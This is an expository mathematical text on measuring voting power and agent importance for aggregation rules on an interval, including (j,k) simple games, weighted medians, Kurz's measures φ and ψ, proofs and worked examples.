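The committee could split its choice into a series of yes-or-no votes on whether the rate should be at least 1%, at least 2%, and so on. If it applies the same simple game to every question, the result is that game's max–min function, for example the median. But no such series can produce the mean, even if the voting rule changes from one question to the next. Suppose member 1 wants 0.2 and member 2 wants 0.8. On whether the value should be at least 0.5, member 1 votes no and member 2 votes yes, and the motion should pass because the mean is 0.5. If member 1 wants 0 instead, both vote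 as before, but the motion should now fail because the mean is 0.4.

### More than two levels

Even ordinary assemblies often let members abstain instead of voting yes or no. Felsenthal and Machover argued in the 1990s that ignoring abstention leads to serious errors in the study of real voting systems, as *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* recounts. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, a resolution needs yes votes from nine of the fifteen members, and none of the five permanent members may vote no. By disregarding abstentions, Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, can represent this rule as a weighted game with quota 39, in which each permanent member has weight 7 and each other member has weight 1. If an abstention counts as a no, a permanent member can block a resolution in this game by abstaining, which the actual rule does not allow.

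Josep Freixas and William Zwicker introduced a more general model in 2003. In a (j,k) simple game, each agent chooses one of j ordered levels, numbered 0 to j − 1, and the rule returns one of k ordered levels, numbered 0 to k − 1. The rule is monotone, and it returns the lowest level if everyone chooses the lowest and the highest if everyone chooses the highest. Simple games are the (2,2) case, and yes-or-no decisions with abstention are the (3,2) case. *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval* (Freixas and Zwicker, 2009) gives pass-fail grading as an example with j input levels and two output levels.

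Weights can still describe the Security Council's voting rule if they depend on the level an agent chooses. For example, a yes can count 1, an abstention 0, and a no 0 from an ordinary member but −6 from a permanent one. A resolution passes if the total is at least 9, so a single permanent member can block it, since fourteen yes votes and one permanent member's no total only 8.

A committee that sets a tax rate in whole percentages plays a (101,101) simple game. The median fits this model, at least when the number of members is odd, but the mean needs a rounding rule because the mean of 10% and 11% is not a whole percentage. Dividing the input levels by j − 1 and the output levels by k − 1 places them all in [0,1], and they fill the interval more densely as j and k grow. In the limit, the rule is a monotone function from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] with the usual boundary values and needs no rounding.

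The names for these functions have changed several times. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces*, published in 2014, calls them continuous simple games. "Continuous" refers to the continuum of options, since the definition does not require continuity and some of the examples have jumps. In the 2018 paper Kurz added a continuity requirement and chose the name "simple aggregation function". A year later Kurz and colleagues dropped the requirement and changed the name to "interval simple game", to match "(j,k) simple game", but described the name as temporary. They say the 2014 name reflects an assumption of continuity, but the 2014 definition does not include one. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* (2020) keeps "interval simple game".

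### Three meanings of "weighted"

The meaning of "weighted" is less clear for votes on an interval than for yes-or-no votes, and *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* proposes three definitions. All three use non-negative weights that sum to 1, and s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is the weighted mean of the inputs.

| Notion | Output | Continuous | Constant-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly weighted | s | always | always |
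| Threshold | 1 if s ≥ q, otherwise 0 | never | never |
| Weighted with a quota function q | q(s) | if q is continuous | if q(y) + q(1 − y) = 1 for all y |

The quota function q must be increasing, with q(0) = 0 and q(1) = 1. It gives a linearly weighted game if q(s) = s and a threshold game if q jumps from 0 to 1. Since the output is q(t) when every input equals t, the game is continuous exactly when q is.

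On an interval, constant-sum means that f(x) + f(1 − x) = 1 for every x, so f is its own dual. A threshold game always fails this condition when every input is ½, because x and 1 − x are then equal, and the two identical outputs sum to 0 or 2. For a quota function, replacing x by 1 − x changes s to 1 − s, which gives the condition in the table. The function q(y) = 3y² − 2y³ satisfies it, but q(y) = y² does not, since at y = ½ the sum is ½ instead of 1.

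On an interval, weights are often easier to identify than in a simple game. In a linearly weighted game, agent i's weight is the output when agent i reports 1 and everyone else reports 0. Threshold games with a quota below 1 also have unique weights. For example, [2; 1, 1, 1] and [5; 4, 3, 2] are the same game as yes-or-no rules, but their threshold versions on the interval differ. Dividing by the total weight gives quotas of 0.667 and 0.556. If all three agents report 0.6, the weighted mean is 0.6 in both games, so the first returns 0 and the second returns 1.

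Every simple game is an intersection of finitely many weighted games, but this does not carry over to voting on an interval. The rule for two agents that returns 1 when x₁x₂ ≥ ¼ and 0 otherwise would need infinitely many threshold games, because the boundary x₁x₂ = ¼ is curved. The paper's example is the rule that returns 1 when the average of the squared inputs is at least ½, and it claims that infinitely many threshold games suffice. However, no intersection of threshold games gives this rule. With two agents, the rule returns 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0 at their midpoint (½, ½). A threshold game that returns 1 at two points also returns 1 at their midpoint, and so does any intersection of such games.

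None of the three definitions covers the weighted median, except when it is a dictatorship. The median is idempotent, so q(t) would have to equal t, and the median would then be a weighted mean. The paper calls its definitions of weightedness the "possibly weakest part of our suggestions" and notes that researchers had not found a satisfactory definition for (j,k) simple games either.

### Outcomes without a formula

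The output of a decision process need not have a formula. A committee's members may influence one another before they decide, so that the result depends on how their opinions develop. Some models of this process still have a formula for the result. Lehrer and Wagner's model assumes that in each round, every agent replaces their opinion with a weighted mean of everyone's opinions, using fixed weights. Suppose two agents have opinions x₁ and x₂. Agent 1 gives weight 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.2 to agent 2's, while agent 2 gives 0.4 to agent 1's and 0.6 to their own. Then (2x₁ + x₂)/3 is the same after every round, and since the two opinions approach each other, both converge to this weighted mean of the initial opinions.

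In the Hegselmann–Krause model, agents listen only to opinions within a fixed distance of their own, so the weights change as opinions move. The outcome has no closed formula, so one has to compute it round by round. For example, with a distance of 0.25 and initial opinions (0, 0.2, 0.45), agent 2 is close enough to both of the others, but agents 1 and 3 are too far apart to influence each other. After one round the opinions are 0.1, 0.217 and 0.325. All three are now within 0.25 of one another, and in the next round they agree on 0.214.

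If agent 3 starts at 0.46 instead, agents 2 and 3 are 0.26 apart. Agents 1 and 2 settle at 0.1, and agent 3 stays at 0.46. Raising agent 3's starting opinion by 0.01 has lowered the median of the final opinions from 0.214 to 0.1. This median is therefore neither continuous nor monotone in the starting opinions, like one agent's final opinion in the earlier two-agent example.

### Power in yes-or-no votes

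Kurz could build on two standard measures of an agent's importance in simple games, both of which count how often the agent's vote decides the result. Agent i is decisive for a coalition S of other agents when v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 1.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index gives every coalition of the other agents the same weight:

PBIᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · sum over S without i of (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

This is the Banzhaf value from Owen's work, in which every other voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. The indices generally do not sum to 1, so researchers often divide each by the total to get shares. Lionel Penrose proposed the index in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

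The Shapley–Shubik index gives every order of the agents the same weight:

SSIᵢ(v) = sum over S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The factor is the probability that exactly the members of S come before agent i in a random order. Each order has exactly one decisive agent, so the indices sum to 1 without adjustment.

Weights are a poor guide to power under both measures. In [7; 5, 4, 3, 1], which is equivalent to [2; 1, 1, 1, 0], the shares are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) under either index. Agents 1 and 3 have equal shares although agent 1 has nearly twice the weight, and agent 4 has a share of zero although it has a fifth of agent 1's weight. Napel gives a similar example of a council whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Under simple majority rule, each member needs exactly one ally, so all three are equally powerful.

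The two indices do not always agree. With weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and quota 4, agent 1 wins with any one partner, and the other four win together. In a random order, agent 1 is decisive unless they come first or last, so their Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5. If the others vote by tossing fair coins, agent 1 is decisive unless all four vote the same way, so their Penrose–Banzhaf index is 1 − 2/16 = 7/8. Each of the other agents has a Penrose–Banzhaf index of 1/8, so agent 1's share of the total is 7/11 ≈ 0.64. Both 3/5 and 7/11 exceed agent 1's share of the weight, which is 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

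When everyone votes by a coin toss, agent i gets the result they voted for with probability ½ + ½ · PBIᵢ. For agent 1 in this game, that probability is 15/16, because agent 1 loses only when all four others vote the opposite way.

Napel also connects the Shapley–Shubik index to decisions on an interval. If all agents draw their ideal points independently from the same continuous distribution, their order is random, and an agent's index is the chance that its ideal point is the weighted median. This works because the output of a weighted median without ties is always one agent's report. With a mean or a product, several agents contribute to the output, so we need a measure that divides the credit among them.

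### Crediting agents for narrowing the range

Kurz started from another interpretation of the Shapley–Shubik index. The agents announce their votes one at a time, in random order, and at some point an announcement settles the result, however the remaining agents vote. For example, if three agents vote no, no, yes in that order under majority rule, the second agent settles the result. If each agent independently votes yes with the same probability p, an agent's chance of settling the result equals its Shapley–Shubik index, whatever the value of p.

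When the output is a number, an announcement may narrow the range of possible outputs without settling the result. Suppose the members of a set T have not announced their inputs yet. By monotonicity, the output is highest if they all report 1 and lowest if they all report 0. The length of the remaining range is

R(T, x) = f(x with 1 for every agent in T) − f(x with 0 for every agent in T).

By continuity, every value in between is still possible. Kurz credits each agent with the amount by which their announcement shortens this range. The importance measure φ averages this credit over all n! orders and over all inputs x, with each input drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1].

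Take f = x₁x₂²x₃³ with inputs (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), announced in the order 1, 2, 3.

| Announcement | Possible outputs afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | |
| x₁ = 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 |
| x₂ = 0.5 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.15 |
| x₃ = 0.9 | 0.036 only | 0.05 |

In the reverse order, agent 3 gets 0.271, agent 2 gets 0.547 and agent 1 gets 0.182. The credits again sum to 1, apart from rounding.

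**Theorem (Kurz).** For every simple aggregation function, the shares φ₁, …, φₙ are non-negative and sum to 1.

To prove it, fix an order and a list of inputs. Let r₀ be the length of the range before anyone has spoken and rₕ its length after h announcements. The agent in position h gets rₕ₋₁ − rₕ. The sum of all the credits is

(r₀ − r₁) + (r₁ − r₂) + … + (rₙ₋₁ − rₙ) = r₀ − rₙ,

because every other term cancels. At the start r₀ = f(1, …, 1) − f(0, …, 0) = 1, and at the end rₙ = 0 because the output is known. The credits thus sum to 1 for every order and every list of inputs, and so do their averages. No credit is negative, since announcing xᵢ replaces a 1 by xᵢ in the highest possible output, which cannot raise it, and a 0 by xᵢ in the lowest, which cannot lower it. ∎

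*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* had already defined φ but only conjectured that the shares sum to 1. Kurz's 2018 paper requires a sum of 1 of every importance measure. It also requires that null agents get 0 and that agents whose inputs can be exchanged without changing the output get equal shares, and φ meets both of these conditions. Together with the theorem, the condition on null agents implies that a dictator gets 1.

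An agent's credit depends on who has already spoken but not on the order in which they spoke. We can therefore replace the n! orders by 2ⁿ sets, as Kurz and colleagues do. Let C(T) be the average of R(T, x) over all inputs. Then

φᵢ(f) = sum over S containing i of (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)!/n! · (C(S) − C(S without i)).

This is the Shapley–Shubik formula with C in place of v, where S consists of agent i and everyone who speaks later. With ten agents, there are only 1,024 sets of agents. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* calls C the average game and points out that different functions can have the same average game. Functions with the same average game have the same shares.

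### Crediting agents for what they can still change

The measure ψ generalises the Penrose–Banzhaf index. It asks how far agent i could move the output if everyone else's input were already fixed. Since f is monotone, agent i gets the highest output by reporting 1 and the lowest by reporting 0. The average difference is

ψ̃ᵢ(f) = average over the other agents' inputs of (f with xᵢ = 1) − (f with xᵢ = 0),

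again for independent, uniform inputs. Dividing by the sum over all agents gives the share ψᵢ. In terms of announcements, ψ̃ᵢ is C({i}), agent i's average credit when speaking last. The difference between the measures is that φ takes every position in the order into account, and ψ only the last.

Kurz notes that Grabisch, Marichal and their co-authors had already defined ψ̃ in a chapter of their book on aggregation functions. *Behavioral analysis of aggregation functions*, their summary of that chapter, explains why we cannot simply use an agent's weight to measure its importance. Weights follow different conventions in different functions. They sum to 1 in a weighted mean, but in a weighted maximum only the largest weight has to be 1. Even where the conventions agree, a weight of 0.5 does not have the same effect in an arithmetic mean as in a geometric one.

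Dividing by the total requires that the total is not 0, which Kurz's proof shows using continuity. If agent i can change the output at some point, then by continuity they can also change it at all nearby points, so the average is positive. Without continuity the total can be 0, as it is for the two-agent rule that returns 1 if both agents report exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. Each agent can change the output only if the other reports exactly 1, which has probability 0 under a uniform distribution, so ψ̃ is 0 for both agents and ψ is undefined. The measure φ still gives each agent ½, because whoever speaks first almost certainly reports less than 1, which settles the output at 0. Dropping continuity, as Kurz and colleagues did in 2019, is therefore harmless for φ but can leave ψ undefined.

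Neither measure depends on the direction of the scale. Reversing the scale replaces f by its dual and x by 1 − x. This leaves the length of every range unchanged, and 1 − x is uniformly distributed if x is.

As a check, we can apply both measures to the multilinear extension of a simple game. This function is linear in each input, so its average over independent, uniform inputs equals its value when every input is ½, which is also its average when everyone votes by coin toss. Hence ψ̃ gives the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a result Kurz takes from Grabisch and colleagues. By the same argument, φ gives the Shapley–Shubik index, because the announcement model gives that index for p = ½.

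### Weighted sums

Kurz found formulas for two families of functions.

**Theorem (Kurz).** Let f(x) = w₁f₁(x₁) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ), where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1, and each fᵢ is a simple aggregation function of one agent. Then φᵢ(f) = ψᵢ(f) = wᵢ for every agent i.

For the proof, consider the range while the agents in T are silent. Each silent agent j contributes wⱼfⱼ(1) − wⱼfⱼ(0) = wⱼ to its length, and the agents who have spoken contribute nothing. So R(T, x) is the total weight of T, whatever the inputs. Agent i's announcement always shortens the range by exactly wᵢ. The average of this credit is wᵢ over all orders, and also over the orders in which agent i speaks last. ∎

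The weighted mean with weights (2, 1, 2) therefore gives shares of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and (x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²)/6 gives (1, 2, 3)/6 under both measures. The shares are proportional to the weights, which is desirable if the weights are meant to express importance.

But the theorem also shows that the shapes of the functions fᵢ don't affect the shares. For f = (x₁¹⁰⁰ + x₂)/2, each agent gets ½, although x₁¹⁰⁰ is close to 0 unless x₁ is close to 1. At x₁ = 0.9 it is still below 0.0001. With uniform inputs, agent 2 accounts for about 94% of the variance of the output. The two measures don't reflect this because they count every possible output equally, however unlikely it is. If agent 1 reports 0.5, that rules out all outputs above 0.5, and agent 1 gets the full credit of ½ even though such a report was expected. A variance-based measure would suit someone who wants to know which input causes most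 of the variation in practice.

### Products of powers

For a product of powers, an agent's credit depends on when they speak. The table shows the calculation of φ₁ for f = x₁x₂²x₃³. While any agent is still silent, the lowest possible output is 0, so the length of the range of possible outputs equals the product of the powers announced so far. The average of xᵃ over [0,1] is 1/(a + 1), so the three factors average ½, ⅓ and ¼.

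| Who speaks before agent 1 | Orders | Average range before | Average range after | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| agent 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| agent 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| agents 2 and 3 | 2 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |

Averaging over the six orders gives

φ₁ = (2 · 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 2 · 1/12)/6 = 35/144.

The same calculation gives 50/144 for agent 2 and 59/144 for agent 3. To compute ψ, we need only the case in which an agent speaks last. The average credits are then 1/12, 1/8 and 1/6, and dividing them by their sum gives ψ = (2, 3, 4)/9.

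| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| φ | 0.243 | 0.347 | 0.410 |
| ψ | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 |

**Theorem (Kurz).** Let f be the product of xᵢ^αᵢ over n ≥ 2 agents, with positive exponents, and let Λ be the product of all the numbers αⱼ + 1. Then

ψᵢ(f) = (αᵢ + 1)/(n + α₁ + … + αₙ)

and

φᵢ(f) = (1/(n! · Λ)) · ( (n − 1)! + αᵢ · sum over T without i of |T|! (n − 1 − |T|)! · (product of αⱼ + 1 over j in T) ).

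Here T is the set of agents who speak after agent i. In the example, Λ = 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. For agent 1 the sum is 2 + 3 + 4 + 24 = 33, so φ₁ = (2 + 33)/144, as before.

In this example φ gives more equal shares than ψ. Agents 1, 2 and 3 get average credits of ½, ⅔ and ¾ when they speak first, so agent 3 gets 1.5 times as much as agent 1. When they speak last, the credits are much smaller, but agent 3 gets twice as much as agent 1. The measure ψ uses only the credits for speaking last, whereas φ is an average in which the larger credits for speaking early count for more.

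The gap between the measures can be much wider. For f = x₁x₂ᵃ, the formulas give ψ₁ = 2/(a + 3) and φ₁ = (a + 3)/(4a + 4). As a grows, ψ₁ tends to 0 but φ₁ tends to ¼. If a is very large, x₂ᵃ is almost always close to 0, so agent 1 can hardly change the output once agent 2 has reported. But if agent 1 reports first, which happens half the time, their report of x₁ rules out every output above x₁, for an average credit of ½. The measure φ suits an engineer who inspects components one after another and wants to know how much each inspection narrows down the machine's condition, while ψ suits someone who wants to know which agent would be worth bribing after the others have committed.

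The formulas also quantify Marichal and colleagues' point about the geometric mean. With weights ¼ and ¾, the arithmetic mean has shares (0.25, 0.75) under both measures. The geometric mean x₁^(1/4) · x₂^(3/4) has shares of about (0.386, 0.614) under φ and (0.417, 0.583) under ψ. The agent with the smaller weight matters more in the geometric mean than in the arithmetic mean because a low report from either agent is enough to keep the geometric mean low.

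### Which inputs to expect

Both measures assume that the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed. This assumption affects the shares except for weighted sums, where each agent's credit always equals their weight. In Kurz and colleagues' example, x₁x₂², φ is (5/12, 7/12) with uniform inputs. If instead every agent is certain to report the same number α, agent 1's share is (1 − α + α²)/2, which is 0.375 for α = ½ and approaches 0.5 as α approaches 0 or 1.

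The Shapley–Shubik index for simple games does not have this problem, because it is the same for every probability p of a yes vote. This no longer holds when agents have a third option. In a three-agent rule that *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* takes from Felsenthal and Machover, a proposal passes if agent 1 votes yes and the other two do not both vote no. If yes, no and abstention are equally likely, agent 1's share is 22/27 ≈ 0.815. But abstentions are rare in some legislatures. If each agent abstains 2% of the time and otherwise votes yes or no with equal probability, the share is about 0.677, close to the ⅔ that agent 1 has when nobody can abstain. Frequent abstention favours agent 1 because the others can block a proposal only if both vote no.

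On an interval, the meaning of "uniform" also depends on the scale used to measure the inputs. Under the rule x₁x₂, the two agents have equal shares. If we instead record agent 1's input as u, where x₁ = u², the same rule is written u²x₂, and assuming that u is uniform raises agent 1's share to 7/12. An analyst therefore needs a reason to treat equal distances on the chosen scale as equally likely, which is hard to find if the scale is only ordinal.

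The definitions are easy to adapt to other distributions. The 2014 paper allows each agent a different probability density and weights the integrals accordingly. The shares under φ still sum to 1, because the credits sum to 1 for every list of inputs, but agents with interchangeable roles may no longer get equal shares. Suppose a machine's condition is x₁x₂, where component 1 almost always reports a value near 1 and component 2 is uniform. If component 1 reports first, the range hardly changes, and component 2 gets nearly all the credit. If component 2 reports first, each gets ½ on average. The shares under φ are therefore about ¼ for component 1 and ¾ for component 2. These shares help in deciding which component to monitor, but they depend on the components' behaviour as well as the rule.

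Kurz and colleagues instead allow any joint density that stays the same when agents exchange their inputs. The inputs can then be correlated, and agents with interchangeable roles still get equal shares. This is closer to the usual purpose of a power index, which, according to Napel, is to compare the roles a rule gives different agents before anyone knows which issues will arise.

Assumptions about the inputs can affect the design of institutions. Suppose several countries send one delegate each to a council, and every delegate follows the majority at home. Penrose wanted all citizens to have the same influence. If the n voters in a country vote independently by coin toss, each has a probability of about √(2/(πn)) of deciding the national vote. A country with four times the population should therefore have only twice the voting power in the council. Napel compares this with decisions on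 an interval, where each delegate represents the median citizen at home and citizens of the same country tend to have similar views. A citizen's chance of being the national median is then 1/n, so a country with four times the population should have about four times the voting power. The two recommendations differ because of both the interval and the assumed correlation. If citizens' views were independent on the interval too, the medians of large countries would vary less than those of small ones and would fall near the middle of the council more often.

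## Weighted medians and axioms for importance, 2017 to the present

Delegates from countries of different sizes can set a common budget by adopting the weighted median of their positions, but they must decide how much weight each delegate should have. Penrose's square-root rule and a rule proportional to population both aim to give every citizen the same influence. The choice between them depends on how similar the views of citizens within a country are. Kurz, Maaser and Napel study how to assign these weights in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017).

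### Weights for delegates

An approximation for large councils shows how the two rules are related. Suppose each delegate takes the position of the median citizen at home, and no delegate has a large share of the weight. If we move up the scale and add up the weights of the delegates we pass, the delegate whose weight brings the total to half is the council's weighted median. The chance that this is delegate i is roughly proportional to wᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is the delegate's weight and dᵢ is the probability density of the delegate's position near the middle of the council. A given citizen of a country with nᵢ inhabitants is the median at home with probability 1/nᵢ. All citizens therefore have the same chance of determining the outcome if wᵢdᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every country.

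If all citizens' views are independent draws from one distribution, the median of n views has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. The density dᵢ and the fair weights are then both proportional to √nᵢ. If countries also differ from one another by much more than this standard deviation, the densities are nearly equal and the fair weights are proportional to nᵢ.

Even very small differences between countries make the proportional rule fairer. Suppose views within each country are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the centre of that interval varies from country to country according to a normal distribution. The table compares a country of one million people with one of four million.

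| Standard deviation of national centres | Spread of the smaller country's median | Spread of the larger country's median | Fair ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00050 | 0.00025 | 2 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00071 | 0.00056 | 3.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.00112 | 0.00103 | 3.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.01001 | 0.01000 | 4.00 |

The square-root rule thus needs citizens of different countries to have almost exactly the same distribution of views.

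In a small council, there may be no weights that produce the desired influence. If the delegates' positions all have the same distribution, a delegate's chance of being the weighted median is their Shapley–Shubik index, which can take only a few values. Kurz reports that, up to relabelling, there are just three weighted games without ties for four agents, seven for five and 175,428 for nine. With four delegates, the possible shares are (1, 0, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (½, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙). None of these is close to population shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Choosing weights to match a target as closely as possible is called the inverse power index problem.

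### The importance of an agent in a weighted median

An agent's chance of being the median is a natural measure of influence for the weighted median, but the importance measure φ also applies to means and products. It measures how much each agent narrows the range of possible outputs when agents announce their inputs in random order. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* states without proof that for a weighted median without ties, φ equals the Shapley–Shubik index of the corresponding weighted game. In 2018 Kurz presented this as a conjecture, after checking it by computer for every such game with up to nine agents. A short argument proves it for all simple games, with or without weights.

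**Theorem.** Let v be a simple game and f its max–min function. Then φᵢ(f) is the Shapley–Shubik index of agent i in v.

For a level t between 0 and 1, say that agent i votes yes at level t if xᵢ ≥ t. The output f(x) is at least t exactly when the agents who vote yes at level t form a winning coalition. The output is therefore the total length of the levels at which the vote passes:

f(x) = ∫₀¹ v({i : xᵢ ≥ t}) dt.

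While some agents are silent, the range of possible outputs consists of the levels at which the vote is still open. An announcement shortens the range by the total length of the levels it settles. Agent i's average credit is thus the integral, over all t, of the chance that agent i settles the vote at level t. Since the inputs are independent and uniform, each agent votes yes at level t with probability 1 − t, independently of the others. The chance of settling such a vote is the Shapley–Shubik index whatever the probability of a yes, so the integral is the index too. ∎

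Take the weighted median for [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] with inputs (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6), announced in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Announcement | Possible outputs afterwards | Levels settled | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.2 | 0 to 1 | none | 0 |
| x₂ = 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.2 and above 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₃ = 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 | none | 0 |
| x₄ = 0.6 | 0.5 only | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 |

Below 0.2, agents 1 and 2 both vote yes and have enough weight to win. Above 0.5, they both vote no, and agents 3 and 4 cannot win without them. Between 0.2 and 0.5, agents 1 and 2 disagree, and agent 4's vote decides the outcome.

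The proof relies on the fact that the probability of a yes does not matter. To see why, consider a unanimity game, in which a proposal passes when every member of a set T votes yes. Agents outside T never settle the result, and the members of T settle it equally often, so each has a share of 1/|T| for any probability. Every simple game is a sum of unanimity games with positive and negative coefficients, and the credits add up in the same way. For example, if a coalition wins when it contains agent 3 or both of agents 1 and 2, the game is the unanimity game of {3} plus that of {1,2} minus that of {1,2,3}. The shares are

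(0, 0, 1) + (½, ½, 0) − (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) = (⅙, ⅙, ⅔).

Kurz and colleagues observed in 2019 that the same reasoning works for any linear way of turning games into functions on the cube that keeps null agents null and interchangeable agents interchangeable. This includes the weighted median, because the max–min function of a simple game is its Choquet integral, which is linear in the capacity. By the same argument, φ gives the Shapley value for a general capacity. In the school example, the subjects' shares under φ are therefore their Shapley values, 0.292, 0.292 and 0.417.

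Ties cause no difficulty for φ. When they can occur, the weighted median is the average of the lower and upper medians, which are the max–min functions of two dual games. Dual games have the same Shapley–Shubik index, and φ of an average is the average of the φ values, so φ is still the index of the game in which half the weight is enough to win. Allowing ties helps the four countries with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the population. With weights (4, 3, 2, 1), a tie arises when delegates 1 and 4 oppose delegates 2 and 3, and the shares are (0.417, 0.25, 0.25, 0.083), much closer to the target than those of any rule without ties. However, delegates can manipulate the average of two middle reports.

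The shares in a weighted median also do not depend on the inputs being uniformly distributed. The roll-call result holds for correlated votes too, as long as exchanging any two agents' votes never changes the probability of a pattern of votes. The votes at every level have this property if exchanging any two agents' inputs leaves the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged. The shares in a weighted median are therefore the same for every such distribution, whereas the shares in x₁x₂² vary with the distribution. As a result, an analyst using an ordinal scale does not need to justify treating equal distances on it as equally likely.

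The calculation changes slightly for rules with constants, because the game can differ from level to level. In max{min(x₁, 0.6), min(x₁, x₂)}, agent 1 alone decides whether the output exceeds any level below 0.6, but above 0.6 both agents' inputs must exceed the level. Agent 1's share under φ is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · ½ = 0.8, and agent 2's is 0.2. If the inputs are not uniformly distributed, these shares depend on the distribution, unless it treats the agents alike, as it does here.

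### The second measure and a correction

The measure ψ is based on how far each agent can move the output when the other inputs are fixed. For a max–min function, this distance is the total length of the levels at which the agent is decisive. The probability that agent i is decisive at level t is the derivative of the multilinear extension at (1 − t, …, 1 − t). Integrating this probability over t gives the Shapley–Shubik index by Owen's diagonal formula. The unnormalised values therefore sum to 1, and ψ and φ agree. Kurz cites the book by Grabisch, Marichal and their co-authors for the general result that ψ gives the Shapley–Shubik index when one extends a simple game by the Choquet integral.

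An appendix to the preprint of Kurz's paper gives figures that contradict this result. For [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] it gives the shares as (12, 5, 5, 5, 5)/32, or 0.375 for agent 1. The correct share for agent 1 is 3/5. If agent 1 reports 1, the weighted median is the highest of the other four reports, which averages 4/5. If agent 1 reports 0, the median is the lowest of them, which averages 1/5. Agent 1 therefore moves the output by 3/5 on average, and each of the others moves it by 1/10. The paper's formula for weighted medians gives the same numbers, and so does the diagonal formula, since the integral of 1 − t⁴ − (1 − t)⁴ is 3/5.

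For [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] the appendix gives unnormalised values of 1/10, 1/30, 1/15 and 1/15, and concludes that an agent with more weight can have less importance. Kurz added the warning "If no error occurred during the computation", but the values are wrong. The game is the same as [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], because in both games agent 1 wins with any partner and the other three win together. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are therefore interchangeable, and the correct values are (½, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙), which the appendix itself obtains for [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. For agents 1 and 2, the error comes from dividing by 5! = 120 instead of 4! = 24. For agents 3 and 4, one of the two sums in the formula is also too small.

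The choice of aggregation function can affect importance more than the choice of measure does. With weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), the shares of agent 1 are:

| Rule | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Weighted median | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Multilinear extension of [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 0.6 | 0.636 |

### A conjecture about uniqueness

An importance measure is more convincing if a few reasonable conditions leave no alternative to it. For simple games, Pradeep Dubey found such conditions in 1975. The Shapley–Shubik index is the only index whose shares sum to 1, which treats interchangeable agents alike, gives null agents nothing and satisfies the transfer axiom. For two functions f and g, the transfer axiom requires

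φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(g) = φᵢ(max{f, g}) + φᵢ(min{f, g}).

For any inputs, max{f, g} and min{f, g} give the same two outputs as f and g. The axiom requires that each agent's total importance also be the same for both pairs of functions.

Dubey's conditions determine the index. The first three give the shares in any unanimity game. Every simple game is a maximum of unanimity games, one for each winning coalition that needs all its members, and the minimum of two unanimity games is again a unanimity game. The transfer axiom then gives the shares for the maximum, as in the calculation of (⅙, ⅙, ⅔) above.

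*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* conjectures that the same four conditions determine φ for functions on the interval. This is true for lattice polynomials, because each is a maximum of minima and Dubey's argument applies unchanged. This gives a second proof that φ is the Shapley–Shubik index for weighted medians without ties. But most simple aggregation functions are not lattice polynomials, and Kurz and colleagues refuted the conjecture for them in 2019.

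Their counterexample is a measure that fixes every agent's input at the same number instead of averaging over the cube. With inputs of ½, it gives shares of (⅜, ⅝) for x₁x₂², whereas φ gives (5/12, 7/12).

This alternative measure satisfies all four conditions because the credits at a single list of inputs satisfy them. The credits sum to 1, null agents get zero credit, and the transfer axiom follows from the identity a + b = max{a, b} + min{a, b}. Interchangeable agents get equal credit because all the inputs are equal. Averaging over any distribution that is symmetric in the agents preserves these properties, so there are infinitely many counterexamples.

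Another counterexample changes the output scale by squaring f before applying φ. Squaring preserves maxima and minima, so the four conditions still hold, but the shares for x₁x₂² become (13/30, 17/30). The conditions therefore determine neither the distribution of the inputs nor the scale of the output.

### Sharing an increase in influence

To single out φ, Kurz and colleagues replaced the transfer axiom with one they call homogeneous increments sharing. This axiom concerns the potential influence of a coalition S, which is how much the output rises when all members of S switch from 0 to 1 and the other agents' inputs stay fixed.

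Suppose we change a function so that the potential influence of S rises by ε whenever the other agents' inputs lie in a certain box, and no other coalition's changes. The axiom requires the members of S to gain equal shares and the other agents to lose equal shares. Each member's gain and each other agent's loss must be proportional to ε and to the volume of the box, with factors that depend only on S.

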